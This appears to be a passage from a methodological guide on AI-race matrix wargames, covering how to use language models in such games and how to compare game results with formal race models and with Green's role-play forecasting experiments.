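| Full player | Cheap rehearsals, or a missing role | Give people the same position and compare their moves |

Objector is the best role to give a language model first. If the group cannot think of any reason why the Chinese laboratory's bargain might fail, a model may generate an objection based on the second training cluster. The players can reject a bad objection at once, so a mistake takes up only a minute. They should give their own objections before they see the model's, or they may stop looking for them. The log should show which objections came from the model.

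A language model that records the game needs closer supervision because its errors are less obvious. Snow Globe's umpire invented plans for players, and a model summarizing a noisy discussion could do the same. The human umpire can project each entry on a screen, as the organizers of the Canadian exercises did with their closing discussions, and keep a recording for disputes.

A model that helps set the odds should have only one card, because several copies of it can outweigh the human players. Adding a model's estimate of 60 percent to the five players' estimates for the inspection bargain raises the median from 30 to 37.5 percent. If the organizers instead add four copies of the model that all give 60 percent, the median rises to 60.

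A model needs the most checking when it acts as a full player, because its moves change the situation for everyone else. If nobody who knows Chinese politics can attend, a model could play the Chinese government, but the other players would then be reacting to moves the real government might not make. Afterwards, the organizers can show a specialist the situations the model faced, without its moves, and ask what the Chinese government would have done. If the specialist's answer differs from the model's move on a given turn, they can replay the game from that turn with a person in the role.

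## Setting a game's findings beside a formal race model

The sponsor of a matrix game may want to check the game's log against a formal race model. Suppose laboratories in the game neglected safety when a rival caught up, and a model predicts the same. How strongly this agreement supports the finding depends on what the game and the model each assume.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters and the less a team can gain by reducing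 safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra disaster risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

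*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. In the third, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. This is the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by choosing a lower one. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI causes a disaster 70 percent of the time.

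The table gives the chance of disaster according to these formulas. Each row after the first changes one quantity.

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability matters more (μ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

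As expected, enmity and extra teams make the race more dangerous. The effect of information is less obvious. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can't react to a narrow lead. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger grows as teams learn more, but their results include exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.4, the risk is 82 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 73 percent if each also knows the other's.

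### Cooperation or sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper published in June, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each side knows the payoffs but chooses without seeing the other's choice. Seeing it wouldn't change either country's decision here.

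Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation can become possible when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, of AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and of dangerous systems spreading to others.

An earlier RAND model has payoffs simple enough to show how risk can change the game. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates,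 each country's payoff falls by *c* to reflect the added danger.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain is then 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

| Cost of danger | The country's choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
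|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

At a cost of 1, accelerating gives the higher payoff in both columns, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 3, each country does best by copying the other, so mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

The two RAND papers reach different conclusions about repeated play. In Root's model, it makes the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues find that countries can sustain cooperation over many rounds if steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime and each expects the other to punish a breach. Calling AI competition a prisoner's dilemma therefore isn't enough to predict what happens when the same rivals keep meeting.

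### What a calculation adds

Readers can find and challenge the assumptions in a formal model. Abraham and colleagues, for example, object that Armstrong's model leaves out the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. This seems partly unfair, since the model includes enmity, which is an incentive to take risks, but a reader can check the objection against the equations. In a matrix game, the umpire may make the corresponding assumption without stating it.

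A model also isolates the effect of one change. In the first table, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent when everyone knows everything, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same figures. If a group halved the hostility in its briefings and played again, the dice rolls would also differ, and probably the arguments too.

Even if a game gives the same result each time, other results may be possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When either firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The paper focuses mainly on equilibria in which firms respond to the current situation and not to past behavior. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is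 high, the firms no longer both race at full speed, and the leader has reason to pause. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria.

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle range. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, both choose unsafe development when its chance of disaster is below about 52 percent, and safe development when it is above about 92 percent. Between those figures, either outcome is stable, and the calculation does not predict which one the players will reach. In a matrix game, people can at least try to reach one of them by making promises or threats.

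Exact results can also seem better founded than they are. The 42 percent risk follows from an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, values chosen here to make the arithmetic easy rather than measured from real laboratories.

### Fitting the inspection bargain into a model

Armstrong's teams can only choose how careful to be, so they cannot offer inspections in return for chips. A modeler who hears about the bargain would have to add an action, then change what the teams know and what they stand to gain. The existing formulas allow a rough approximation, using the two teams in the first row of the table:

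- The inspectors reveal how capable the Chinese laboratory is. If this moves the race from the second information case to the third, the risk rises from 33 to 42 percent.
- The chips help the Chinese laboratory catch up. If the leader's margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, the risk in that particular race rises from 50 to 70 percent.
- The deal may build trust. When everyone knows everything, the average risk for these teams is (6*e* − *e*²)/12, which falls below the original 33 percent once enmity drops below 0.76.

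The bargain can therefore look dangerous or helpful in the model, depending on how much trust the modeler assumes it creates. The model is still useful for a second matrix game, because the players can now argue about whether inspections would reduce enmity by a quarter and whether that would make up for a smaller lead.

The model leaves out much of the original argument. The inspections are one-sided, whereas in Armstrong's third case everyone learns about everyone else. The formulas don't include a Congress that might block the licenses. In the one-round games of Root and of Abraham and colleagues, both countries choose at once, so these games can't address whether the inspectors or the chips should arrive first. Abraham and colleagues list sequential moves and incomplete information among the extensions they would like to see.

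Inspections can still be modeled. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the White House accord, one of the example game's starting facts.

### Green's forecasting experiments

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compares game theorists with role-players as forecasters. It begins with a New Zealand electricity company whose executives acted out how its competitors would behave in a new market. The result contradicted their expectations, so they ignored it and turned to game theory, which didn't help. A company manager later told Green that the role-play had been right.

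To test the methods, Green used descriptions of real conflicts, most with disguised names, and lists of decisions the parties might have made. Some students read a description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green emailed the same material to game theorists, and 21 of the 558 people he contacted made forecasts. Other students each took a role and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. In that dispute, 18 of the 22 groups reached a decision that matched the real agreement.

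In the five conflicts where the parties interacted, the game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, the students using their own judgment 27 percent and the role-players 61 percent. Green reports two replies, one from Erev and colleagues and one from Goodwin, both suggesting that game theorists might do better with some types of conflict than others. Green therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). The game theorists averaged 39 percent on these, still below the role-players' 63 percent.

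The combined results cover eight conflicts. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts, and the averages give each conflict equal weight.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Student role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
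| Telecommunications takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's complaint about pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |
| **Number of forecasts** | | **354** | **101** | **105** |

Role-play did best in every conflict. The game theorists' accuracy ranged from 0 to 75 percent, but they made only seven forecasts for the takeover and eight for the water dispute, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses would make a large difference. Experience didn't seem to help. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the others.

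These experiments tested game theorists, but Green found no evidence that any of them built a formal model, so his results can't show that role-play predicts better than models like Armstrong's or Root's. He suggested a study that would require the theorists to build one. He also accepted that eight conflicts are a small sample and that game theory might work better on other types of conflict.

The role-plays also differed from matrix games in having no umpire or dice, because the groups settled the conflicts themselves. The negotiation in which the Chinese laboratory persuades two governments to accept inspectors works similarly, but a dice roll decides whether Congress blocks the licenses.

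All the forecasters chose from a list, and for six of the eight conflicts the list was written after the conflict ended. Nobody can yet write a list with that hindsight for AI competition in 2027. A list also leaves no room for an unexpected move, and Green states that he did not test whether the methods help people generate strategic ideas. None of the conflicts concerned AI, and students probably know more about pay disputes than about how Beijing would treat foreign inspectors.

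### A procedure for comparing them

A fair comparison starts with the assumptions of both the game and the model. For the example game and Armstrong's model, the list might look like this:

| | Armstrong and colleagues' model | Example matrix game |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Teams that differ only in capability | Three laboratories and three governments |
| Choices | One level of safety, chosen once | Any action that players can give reasons for, over six turns |
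| Goals | Fixed values for winning, losing and disaster | Goals that players draw from their briefings |
| Information | One of three fixed cases | Open arguments, private facts and a few secret moves |
| Ending | A team builds the first powerful AI | The sixth turn, in mid-2028 |

The last row rules out one comparison, because the game may end before anyone builds such an AI and so never reach the event whose probability the model calculates. Analysts can still compare what happens to safety along the way. They should also check whether the designer borrowed assumptions from the model. If the briefings say that the first laboratory to finish takes everything, players who neglect safety may simply be following the briefing.

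The analysts then mark which moves the model can express.

| Move in the game | Place in Armstrong's model |
|---|---|
| The trailing US laboratory drops its external auditor | A lower level of safety |
| A laboratory hires away its rival's engineers | A change in starting capabilities, not a choice |
| The chip-producing state publishes its orders | More information, if orders reveal capability |
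| The Chinese laboratory trades inspections for chips | A change in information, capability and perhaps enmity |
| The two governments use their incident channel | None |

The report should include these marks. If only 8 of the game's 36 arguments correspond to something in the model, any agreement between the game and the model applies to those 8, and the model provides no evidence for or against the other 28.

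The analysts can next compare directions of effect, meaning whether something makes the race safer or more dangerous. Suppose that across several runs, laboratories become more careful after inspectors arrive. In the first row of Armstrong's table, more information raises the risk, so the game and the model give opposite results. The analysts should look for the assumption that explains the difference before deciding that one of them is wrong.

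In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in this model keep adjusting their speed, while Armstrong's teams choose once, so a six-turn game is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model in this respect. The game's log can also help, since players may have given "we would see them speeding up" as a reason for slowing down.

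The last step is to compare magnitudes, but only if both figures measure the same thing, which they rarely do in the example. The 42 percent is a calculated risk of disaster, the inspection bargain's 72 percent came from counting reasons, and the 30 percent for a move that appears in three of ten runs is its frequency among the groups that played.

None of these figures is a real-world probability, though the share of runs is especially easy to mistake for one. In Green's experiments, the most common role-play decision was right in seven of eight conflicts, but the share of groups that chose the real decision ranged from 29 to 90 percent. Role-play was good at identifying the most likely decision, but that doesn't show that the share of groups choosing a decision measures its probability.

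In a report, mistakes at each stage might look like this:

| Mistake | Misleading sentence | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out assumptions | "The game and the model independently confirm that rivalry undermines safety." | "Both link rivalry to less safety, but the briefings and the model each assume that finishing first matters greatly." |
| Treating a missing move as a result | "According to the model, inspections make no difference." | "The model has no inspections, so it gives no result about them." |
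| Comparing sizes too early | "The model's risk of 42 percent confirms the players' estimate of 40 percent." | "The model's figure is a risk of disaster. The players estimated the chance that a release would go wrong." |
| Reading runs as probabilities | "There is a 30 percent chance that a Chinese laboratory will offer inspections." | "Players offered inspections in three of ten runs." |

Green's figures show that students' role-plays forecast eight past conflicts with an average accuracy of 62 percent, against 31 percent for game theorists. They don't compare a matrix game with a formal race model, so a report would make a similar mistake if it cited them as a reason to trust the game more than the model.
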